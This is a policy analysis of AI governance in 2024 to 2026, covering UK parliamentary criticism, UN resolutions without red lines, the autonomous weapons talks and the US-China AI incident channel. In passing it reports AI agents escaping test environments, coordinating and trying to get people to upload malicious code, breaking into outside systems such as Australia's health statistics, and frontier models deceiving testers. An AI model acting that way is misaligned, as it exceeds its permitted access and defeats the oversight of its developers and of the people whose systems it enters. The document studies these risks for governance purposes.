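The most detailed criticism came in November from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee listed ten gaps in British rules. The first is that nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. Others include the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to halt a deployment. The committee wrote that the institute's voluntary arrangements do not guarantee that it will see new models before release, or that anything will happen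 if it disagrees with a company about safety. It recommended new laws, a duty on developers to prevent harm, and an international convention on AI safety, and asked for evidence on how the UK could secure the convention in 2027.

### What ministers said in autumn 2026

On 7 September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that over the summer AI agents had broken out of test environments, coordinated with one another and tried to get real people to upload malicious code (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). He concluded that existing security practices and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". If he is right, the incidents weaken the case for new prohibitions but support making good practice compulsory, which Narayan did not propose for frontier developers. He announced £115 million for AI biosecurity and a team to respond to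 incidents, and pointed to a cybersecurity bill for essential services. One of the incidents had happened at the AI Security Institute, which halted the work and tightened its controls.

At the Labour conference later that month, Narayan argued that the UK had already effectively banned superintelligence. He said that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

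The claim is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer can lawfully train on material it owns or has licensed. One that uses other people's work without permission risks a civil lawsuit, but only from the owners of that work. Copyright also does nothing about models trained abroad. In Getty Images v Stability AI, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. The shortage of data centres is a condition of British industry that the government is trying to change.

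Narayan has left other options open. In a 23 September letter to the Commons committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that the "full range of potential interventions" was under consideration. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

Burnham changed the tone on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other parliamentary committees. He quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute, which believed, with great uncertainty, that AI could "advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants an agreement based on four guardrails:

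1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. AI serves good purposes such as medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The UK will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. Burnham plans to use the presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, shows Burnham was open to placing the independent experts inside AI companies, an idea Dario Amodei endorsed in his essay the same day. Burnham called the four points the start of a conversation, and none of them yet specifies what a developer may not build.

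When asked about an AI bill, Burnham said international principles should come first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the target for the compact is the G20 summit in November 2027 and that the government has no timetable for legislation. Burnham accepted that the pace of AI might force governments to act sooner.

### Legislation and testing compared

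The EU's AI Office has strong powers over frontier models but few staff to use them. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than a hundred technical experts, by Narayan's count, but cannot make a company hand over a model. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Enforcing an international red line would require both the expertise to detect a violation and the authority to act on it.

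There is a reasonable argument for Burnham's order of events. As the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges, companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. The UK is also a smaller market than the EU, so a company that disliked British rules could more easily withhold a product. But the EU regulates these companies by controlling access to its market, and Britain could do the same. Waiting also weakens the UK's position in the G20, where it will be asking other countries to accept independent checks that its own law does not require.

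The EU and the UK have taken similar action on one subject, intimate images made with AI without consent. Narayan says he was proud to be the minister who banned the use of AI to create such images of women and girls, and the EU now bans systems that produce them. The harm was visible, the victims were identifiable and hardly anyone defended the practice. Legislators have none of these advantages in addressing loss of control over AI, at least until it has done serious damage.

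### "Red line" by name

The EU came close to adopting the term "red lines" in 2019. The Commission had appointed an expert group to write ethics guidelines for AI, and one member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, helped draft a list of red lines. It included autonomous weapons, social scoring by the state and AI that humans can no longer understand or control. Metzinger wrote afterwards that industry representatives and others had pressed to remove the phrase, and the group instead published a shorter list of "critical concerns". Article 5 of the AI Act later banned social scoring, but the Act uses the term "prohibited AI practices" rather than "red lines".

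Burnham's announcement contains "line in the sand" and "guardrails", but not "red line". His core principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", is almost the same as the one in China's 2023 initiative. Neither the UK nor China has said how to establish that humans have lost control of a system, or who would have the authority to decide.

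## Why UN General Assembly resolutions of 2024 and 2025 contain no red lines

The UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, adopted four major resolutions on civilian AI between March 2024 and August 2025, and none of them contains a red line. Governments weakened a plan to negotiate rules on AI during the 2025 talks, but the later drafts contained no prohibitions to remove. The Assembly finished all four texts before the Global Call appeared in September 2025. Prohibitions are part of the UN's separate talks on weapons, where governments agreed in November 2026 to start drafting rules.

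### The four resolutions

The United States led the first resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (78/265, 2024). It promotes AI as a way to reach the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 17 aims for 2030. Introducing it, the American representative spoke of existential challenges and said that the world must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. However, the resolution's list of risks includes discrimination, loss of privacy, unreliable information, accidents and malicious actors, but not weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. Less than five months earlier, at Bletchley, the United States had acknowledged the dangers of biotechnology and of models that defy human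 intent.

China led the second resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (78/311, 2024). It asks richer countries to share knowledge, training, technology and money with poorer ones. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reported that it had more than 140 sponsors. The United States supported it, and China had co-sponsored the earlier American resolution.

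The third text, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, is an annex to resolution 79/1, the Pact for the Future. Sweden and Zambia led the negotiations. The compact covers digital technology in general, and AI governance is the last of its five objectives. Governments accepted one direct restraint on their own conduct, a commitment to "refrain from Internet shutdowns", but nothing as direct on AI. They also agreed to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI.

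Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on the fourth resolution, 79/325, which set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The dialogue brings together governments, companies, researchers and campaigners for up to two days a year.

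| Resolution | Led by | Adopted without a vote | Purpose | Strongest limit on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/265 | United States | 21 March 2024 | Trustworthy AI for development | States should "refrain from or cease" certain uses that conflict with human rights |
| 78/311 | China | 1 July 2024 | Help for developing countries | International law and human rights "must be respected" |
| 79/1, Global Digital Compact | Sweden and Zambia | 22 September 2024 | Digital cooperation | Governments will promote "robust human oversight" |
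| 79/325 | Costa Rica and Spain | 26 August 2025 | Creates the Panel and the Dialogue | None; human oversight is a topic for discussion |

### The passage on human rights in resolution 78/265

The fifth paragraph of 78/265 comes closest to a red line. In it, the Assembly calls on states, and "where applicable" others, to stop using, or not start using, an AI system if it is "impossible to operate" without breaking international human rights law or if it creates "undue risks" to people's enjoyment of human rights. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Red Line Challenge*, a commentary in favour of red lines, cites the passage as something the United States has already backed.

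As a statement of principle, that is fair. As a rule, the passage is weak, mainly because of four choices of wording:

- **"Calls upon."** This is a recommendation, like nearly everything the Assembly addresses to states.
- **"Use."** The resolution divides the life of an AI system into eleven stages, from pre-design to decommissioning, and this request covers only one of them. A company could develop and sell such a system without going against it.
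- **"Impossible to operate."** Almost any system has some lawful use. Police who identify protesters with facial recognition can also find a missing child with it, so their government can argue that lawful operation is possible.
- **"Undue."** The word implies that some risks are acceptable, and somebody has to weigh them against the benefits. A red line is supposed to hold whatever the benefit. Here each government does its own weighing.

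The Assembly did not name any systems that fail the test, give anyone the job of checking, or attach any consequence to ignoring the request. The first half of the passage adds little for states, which must already obey the human rights treaties they have joined, but it adds more for companies because those treaties do not bind them directly.

Stronger proposals already existed. Computer Weekly's *UN human rights chief calls for moratorium on AI technologies* reported that in 2021 Michelle Bachelet, who then held that post, called for a ban on AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law and a moratorium on selling and using high-risk systems until adequate safeguards existed. Amnesty International (2024) cites her report as a call to "expressly ban" the applications that cannot comply. The Assembly's wording is so close to Bachelet's that the drafters probably knew hers. If so,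 they kept her test of compliance with human rights law but replaced the ban with a request and left out the moratorium.

In a May 2023 policy brief on what the Global Digital Compact might contain, Secretary-General António Guterres also suggested that states "consider prohibitions" on applications whose effects cannot be justified under human rights law. The final compact does not include this suggestion.

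### What governments removed from the drafts

Guterres's suggestion had disappeared by May 2024. The first revised draft of the compact, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024), has no prohibition in its section on AI. It includes an "International Contact Group on AI Governance", in which government officials responsible for AI safety would have met every year to compare ways of managing risk. Under the draft, the scientific panel would also have contributed to common definitions, assessment methods and measures to reduce risks.

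In the final compact, the Dialogue replaced the contact group, and the panel lost those tasks. A small group of safety officials would have been better placed than a two-day public conference to work out the shared thresholds that ministers had promised at Seoul that same month, though we can only guess whether they would have done so.

The clearest retreat, in the summer of 2025, concerned what the Dialogue should lead to. In the second revision of the draft resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the outcome was a chapter in a planned review of the compact. The draft of 24 June went further and proposed a full General Assembly resolution on AI governance. Three weeks later, the fourth revision reduced this to a declaration, and the version the Assembly adopted reduced it again.

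| Version | Planned outcome |
|---|---|
| Second revision, 4 June 2025 | "A substantive chapter on AI governance" in the review of the compact |
| Third revision, 24 June 2025 | A General Assembly resolution on AI governance, adopted before the review |
| Fourth revision, 17 July 2025 | Negotiations between governments on a declaration |
| Adopted text, 26 August 2025 | Consultations between governments "to agree on common understandings" |

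CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, reports in *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) that the proposed resolution was contentious in the talks, but does not identify the governments that objected. Even the June plan would have produced a non-binding text, and it did not require that text to forbid anything. But governments would have had to negotiate the wording line by line, and a state that wanted red lines could have proposed them. Under the adopted version, governments may still agree on something in 2027, but it may not be a resolution or even a declaration.

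None of these last three drafts prohibits any kind of AI. The simplest explanation is that no government pressed hard for a prohibition, although that is an inference from the drafts.

### Why the texts stayed weak

All four resolutions passed without a vote, as no delegation insisted on one. The Assembly can also decide by majority, as it did over American objections when it appointed the panel's members in February 2026, but the sponsors wanted consensus. The American representative said in 2024 that her country had worked with more than 120 others on a text that would cement consensus. *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, presented the adoption of 79/325 by consensus as a sign of broad international support.

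Consensus gives reluctant governments a lot of power over wording. On 17 July 2025 the ambassadors leading the talks, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), put the fourth revision under a "silence procedure", which meant it would go forward unless a government objected by 1 p.m. the next day. The Assembly adopted a weaker version more than five weeks later, so at least one government almost certainly objected. The negotiators of the compact had used the same procedure a year earlier for the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024). Any of the 193 member states could have objected to a ban on an AI capability.

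All four texts are restricted to non-military AI, and the restriction in 79/325 grew stricter from draft to draft. In the June 2025 draft, the resolution "focuses on" the non-military domain. By July, the resolution and everything the Panel and the Dialogue do were "limited to" that domain. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), from Global Partners Digital, a digital-rights organisation that followed the talks, warned that this might exclude many systems with both civilian and military uses.

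The resolutions' restriction to non-military AI, like the military exclusion in the EU's AI Act, rules out limits on autonomous weapons and on AI control of nuclear launches. Governments probably wanted to protect their armed forces' freedom of action and keep military AI in disarmament forums. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, told reporters in July 2024 that the military side was also very important, and he supported a separate Assembly resolution on it. But the restriction cannot explain why the resolutions leave out self-replication or models that deceive their developers, since those dangers can arise in civilian systems. It also does not bind the Security Council, which discussed the risks of advanced AI in September 2026.

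According to Global Partners Digital, China and the G77, a group of more than 130 developing countries, said in June 2025 that they could not support the draft as it stood. They wanted arrangements that put support for developing countries first, including help with writing their own AI policies and laws. Financing had also been a key point throughout the earlier compact talks, according to the South Centre's *Global Digital Compact* (2025). The compact's May 2024 draft proposed a global AI fund starting with $100 million, but the final text asked the Secretary-General only for "innovative voluntary financing options".

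Expanding access to AI does not have to come at the expense of safety. A country with no frontier developers would give up little by accepting a ban on, for example, models that copy themselves without permission, and the ban would protect it too. A more plausible explanation for the missing red lines is the fear that rich countries would use safety rules to withhold technology. Resolution 78/311 calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, and on the day it passed, Fu argued that planned American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI were inconsistent with this. A red line on capabilities would need some mechanism to stop countries from acquiring them, and China had reason to worry about how the United States would use that mechanism. No negotiator's account confirms that this fear kept prohibitions out of the resolutions.

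Sovereignty also shaped the texts. In resolution 78/265 the Assembly encourages states to act in line with their "distinct national regulatory and governance approaches", and the compact has similar language about national policies and priorities. The G77 and China insisted that member states should have primacy in governing AI. On the day the Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, Russia tried to add a sentence barring the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the amendment. Most governments therefore did not want such a blunt statement of sovereignty, though they were willing to keep the milder clauses. The United States did not openly reject global governance at the UN until September 2025, a month after the last of the four resolutions. It may have argued privately against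 the proposed AI resolution that summer, but the published accounts contain no record of this.

Giving governments the leading role could in principle help establish a red line, because only governments can conclude a treaty. Some organisations outside government wanted that role reduced. Global Partners Digital feared that governments would shut everyone else out, so it asked that the Dialogue "stay away from purely state negotiated outcomes", which would normally include an international ban.

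The mandate of the new bodies makes it hard for them to propose red lines later. The Panel's annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger and assess the evidence on ways to reduce it, but it cannot tell governments to prohibit anything. Negotiators chose this limit deliberately, keeping the words "non-prescriptive summary report" in every revision from June onwards. The two chairs of each Dialogue write a summary that commits nobody to anything. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change works under a similar rule, and its reports have still informed treaties. But governments negotiated those treaties separately, and there are no such negotiations for AI.

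### Prohibitions in the disarmament talks

Guterres has been more direct about weapons. In his New Agenda for Peace, published in July 2023, he asked states to conclude a binding agreement by 2026 on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention. The agreement would ban weapons that operate without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the laws of war, and regulate the rest, according to CADE's *Digital technologies in UN Secretary-General’s Policy Brief*.

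Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes growing support for the two-part structure that Guterres favours. A group of government experts has been working through a draft known as the "rolling text", which has a section on prohibitions and regulations. The group's mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate elements of an instrument, binding or not.

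The test for a prohibited weapon in the two-part structure resembles the human rights passage in 78/265, since both refer to systems that nobody could use lawfully. Taken alone, such a test mostly forbids what is already illegal. In Geneva, though, governments have gone on to argue about which weapons it covers:

- China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons. Most states wanted to drop it, partly because it might leave out weapons that injure people or damage objects.
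- India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only weapons that can identify, select and engage a target. Most others thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra word could narrow the scope too far.
- Most states endorsed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". The United States regarded this as useful guidance and denied that existing law requires it, while Austria and Pakistan argued that the law already does so implicitly.

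Bruun and her co-authors think the disputes over definitions reflect states' interests in having particular weapons covered or excluded. A red line for frontier AI would probably lead to similar disputes over what counts as self-replication or loss of control. No UN body has started to define either term.

In the General Assembly, supporters of new rules on weapons have been willing to put resolutions to a vote. Austria and its partners proposed the Assembly's first two resolutions on autonomous weapons, which passed by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023 and by 166 to 3 a year later. A third passed in December 2025, this time with the United States among the few opponents. In 2025 the Assembly also adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command and control, which urges nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control. More than 110 countries voted for it, over 40 abstained, and the United States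 and Russia voted against.

These votes show that the Assembly can adopt a demand when a group of governments sponsors it and accepts that some members will vote against it. However, the two countries with the largest nuclear arsenals voted against the resolution on nuclear command. A resolution setting red lines on frontier AI could pass with the same weakness if the United States or China voted no.

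The Geneva weapons talks work by consensus, like the civilian AI talks, so consensus alone cannot explain why the civilian texts lack prohibitions. The weapons talks had advantages the civilian talks lacked. Earlier treaties had banned whole classes of weapons, the laws of war supplied a legal test, and a committed group of states kept pursuing the subject. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to move towards negotiations on the basis of the rolling text. The experts also had a mandate to produce elements of an instrument, while the Dialogue is only required to hold discussions.

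On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draw up a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. Governments will therefore miss Guterres's target of a binding ban by 2026. Still, they have agreed to write international rules for autonomous weapons, which they have not done for civilian AI.

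### The Panel and the Dialogue in 2026

The Panel issued its first report in June 2026, four months after the Assembly appointed its members. According to Johnson's article for the UN's news service, *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, the report warned of "catastrophic harm", whether from AI acting alone or from people misusing it, and found that neither scientists nor governments were keeping up with the technology. The Bletchley Declaration contains a similar warning of catastrophic harm, but the Panel's carries a different kind of authority because the Assembly appointed its members, with a balance of regions and no more than two experts of any one nationality.

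Yoshua Bengio, one of the Panel's chairs, signed the Beijing scientists' red lines in 2024. At the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, he described "highly concerning" tests in which frontier models deceived humans and recognised that they were being tested. The Beijing statement had a red line against such deception. Bengio can report the evidence for such a rule as chair, but the Panel cannot recommend it because its mandate is non-prescriptive.

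Guterres used the Dialogue to ask for worldwide controls. He said that in high-stakes decisions in justice, healthcare and policing, "machines can inform, but humans must decide". His most specific proposal was an AI Child Safety Pledge, under which companies would not release a system that children can use unless it had child-specific safety tests and independent oversight, and would not let their AI generate sexual images of children. The rule on images is a red line because no benefit or safeguard would excuse a breach. But it would be a pledge, and it covers a harm that the EU banned by law the same month.

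The other concrete result Guterres announced was that more than 20 countries had backed his plan for a UN-supported network to help countries build their AI skills and resources. He also argued that "safety travels with the technology" once countries share the same tests, measures of risk and rules on who is responsible. Sharing these would be useful groundwork for common thresholds, but the resolution gives the Dialogue no authority to set them.

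On 24 November, Euronews reported that Guterres had called for a global framework within a year, saying international oversight was needed to keep humanity in control of the technology. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

The UN's existing timetable barely fits that deadline. The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, and its chairs will then consult governments on the "common understandings". The results will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Governments could meet Guterres's deadline through this process only if they held the review early in the session and immediately turned those understandings into a framework. At the review, they may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue should continue.

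## The US–China dialogue and incident channel of 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. This is their first standing arrangement on AI risk, and they negotiated it directly, outside the UN and the AI summits. Neither government accepted a limit on what its developers may build. By early December the two governments had not said publicly what counts as an incident, and it was unclear whether the round of talks planned for November had taken place.

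### The talks and statement of 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed the previous November. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement, and they announced no second round before Biden left office.

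On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment in nearly the same words. This red line is narrow, and neither country had said it wanted to hand that decision to a machine. The leaders did not define human control or provide a way to verify it, so an officer with two minutes to approve a computer's recommendation might satisfy the wording.

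### From New York to Washington

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, but the arrangement on AI took shape in September. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for talks that focused on trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that experts saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management, despite mistrust and American accusations that China was stealing AI technology.

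China's commerce ministry called these talks the two sides' first dialogue on AI, according to a CCTV News headline of 24 September. That description leaves out the earlier Geneva talks, but it probably explains why both governments later referred to the "next" exchange.

Trump played down the prospects on 24 September, the main day of Xi's state visit. He wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). But in their meeting that day, Xi proposed continuing the dialogue and working together to prevent the misuse of AI. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs.

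Late on the night of 25 September, the White House published the US–China arrangement on AI in a fact sheet, and the Chinese government published its own version the next day. Earlier on 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) had noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders finished the visit without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand.

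### The two texts compared

The American text is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's passage on AI next to the one from China's State Council. Each passage is only three sentences long.

| Subject | White House | China's State Council |
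|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | They agreed on "the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | They agreed to establish one "for SI incidents" | They agreed to establish one "for AI incidents" |

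Apart from the name of the technology, the passages match almost word for word, so officials had clearly negotiated them. The US government described the dialogue as already established, while the Chinese government wrote that the two sides had agreed to establish it. Both wrote only that they had agreed to set up the channel. The American version has "by" November where the Chinese has "in" November, a small difference that would allow an earlier meeting to count.

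The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence". China has not confirmed this in its published accounts. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses "AI" throughout, as does the official Chinese account of the leaders' meeting in November.

Under Trump's executive order, the two names mean the same thing, but that could change if Congress adopts a narrower definition. The United States could then argue that an accident involving an ordinary model was not an "SI incident", while China still expected a report.

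The two leaders did not sign a joint document on AI. They did agree that their countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to the Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree* (2026).

### How an incident channel could help

An incident channel could help if, for example, an AI agent escaped from a test at an American company and broke into a Chinese bank. Chinese investigators might trace the attack to servers in the United States and suspect an American intelligence agency. Washington could use the channel to quickly explain that nobody had ordered the attack, identify the model and describe how to block it. China could do the same if one of its models escaped. OpenAI's agents had already broken into outside systems in 2026.

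Some have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Washington and Moscow set up that hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, when messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive. During the Six-Day War in 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used it to explain that American aircraft were going to investigate an attack on a US ship, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake their purpose.

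A US–Soviet agreement from 1971 is a closer parallel. It required each country to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The published terms of the AI channel contain no comparable definition of a reportable incident.

### What the governments left undefined

In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not said publicly what would count as an incident, who would staff the channel, or what either side should do after an alert.

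The lack of a definition matters because many incidents are ambiguous. In June 2026 an agent got into Australia's health statistics, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached records about individual patients. If the database had been Chinese, American officials might have considered the intrusion too minor to report, while Chinese officials might have treated any unauthorised entry into a government system as a threat to national security. A model that deceived its testers but never left the laboratory would be even harder to classify.

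Who staffs the channel affects how quickly a warning gets through and who acts on it. A channel between military duty officers could operate day and night, whereas one between finance officials might be better suited to explaining an incident afterwards. Bessent and He Lifeng have led the talks so far, but their ministries will not necessarily run the line. Connecting it to the trade talks would make it easier for either government to suspend it in a trade dispute. China suspended several military contacts with the United States in 2022, and in February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US shot down a Chinese balloon.

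Even a prompt warning may not help if the recipient does not know how to respond. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries have neither shared criteria for giving notice nor a common understanding of what to do next. One side could therefore still mistake a technical accident for an attack. A government that had ordered an attack could also falsely call it an accident, so the recipient would want technical evidence. That evidence might reveal a company's secrets or a weakness that the other country could exploit. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even that.

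Some people on the Chinese side wanted the November talks to settle these questions. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a social-media account linked to Chinese state television, cites a person close to China's negotiators who said that time had been short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specifics in November. The account listed three possible topics:

- standards for classifying and grading AI risks, including which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control
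- rules on which incidents to report, how fast and in how much detail, and what to do about a failure to report
- a place for AI within wider US–China exchanges, with more countries taking part in the discussion

According to the account, the channel could not remain a verbal promise. The account went further than the published agreement, especially in proposing consequences for a government that stays silent, but it is not an official negotiating position. It also quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggested that his state could start cooperating with China before the federal government did.

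Bessent described a different agenda in a speech on 10 November, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", and he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". His topics overlap with the Chinese list, but the governments could share testing methods without agreeing on which results are unacceptable.

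### What happened in November

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate round of the dialogue. Xinhua's official Chinese account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention one. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece published by the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November, had a caption that still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. The governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue.

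The most important result, if the two governments agree on it, concerns military AI. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. This would extend the 2024 commitment well beyond nuclear weapons. But Bessent described its scope in three ways:

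- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

The first version would restrict even a ship's automatic defences against missiles. The third would allow a commander to start an operation and leave every later choice of target to machines. The United States has also opposed new rules on autonomous weapons at the UN, which makes the broadest version hard to believe.

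In the Chinese account, Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but the account does not mention a military agreement. Xi may well have agreed with Trump in conversation. But without a published text from both sides, other governments cannot tell what either country has promised, and the evidence for this commitment is weaker than for the one in 2024.

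Trump gave another account in an interview with NBC. He said that he and Xi favoured at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In September, he had expected no guardrails at all. On the same day as the interview, however, he said he opposed strong AI regulation and would not allow it.

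### Applying the four tests

The September arrangement does not prohibit anything, so either government could warn the other about a dangerous model and continue developing it. The Shenzhen understanding would contain a red line if both governments confirmed Bessent's account, but they would still have to choose among his three versions.

No one has set a limit, either. Until the governments define what counts as an incident, each can decide for itself when to send a warning, so they lack even a shared threshold for warnings.

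Neither government has announced any way to check whether the other is reporting honestly. Each would also depend on its own companies to report accidents in their labs. The United States has no federal law comparable to California's reporting rules, so the federal government might learn of an incident too late to warn China.

The published texts include no penalty for failing to send a warning. The other country could complain or withdraw from the dialogue, but by withdrawing it would lose a source of information.

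### A first step or a substitute

Supporters see the arrangement as a confidence-building measure that makes rivals less likely to misread each other. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management "suggests an effort to make that stability more durable". Contacts between officials can continue when their leaders are less friendly than Trump and Xi were in September. The 2024 talks produced no lasting mechanism of this kind.

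Critics can point out that the two countries are still racing while they talk about risk. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that Kratsios repeated his objection to global governance after the September agreement. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

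The Cold War gives each side some support. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months after they agreed on the hotline. The hotline reduced the danger of a misunderstanding, but it did not restrain the arms race, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing for more than two decades.

There is little sign that the new arrangement replaced limits the two governments would otherwise have agreed to, since Trump had ruled out guardrails before the summit. The arrangement could still reduce pressure on both governments to do more, especially if they present further meetings as achievements in themselves.

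The incident channel's best chance of leading to a red line is through defining an incident. To decide which failures to report, officials would have to agree on what it means for humans to lose control of a model, which neither government has defined. They could later use the same definition in a prohibition. Abiri suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which would move the dialogue from warning about accidents to preventing them. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

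## The leaders' call, the Security Council meeting and the Paris Declaration of late 2026

While the United States and China were agreeing on an incident channel, other governments were working on broader texts. Norway and Finland launched a leaders' call for control of frontier AI on 21 September 2026, and France brought the subject to the UN Security Council two days later. By late October, 29 countries had joined the call. On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration. Neither text forbids anything, but the leaders' call goes further than the declaration by proposing an institution that would bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold.

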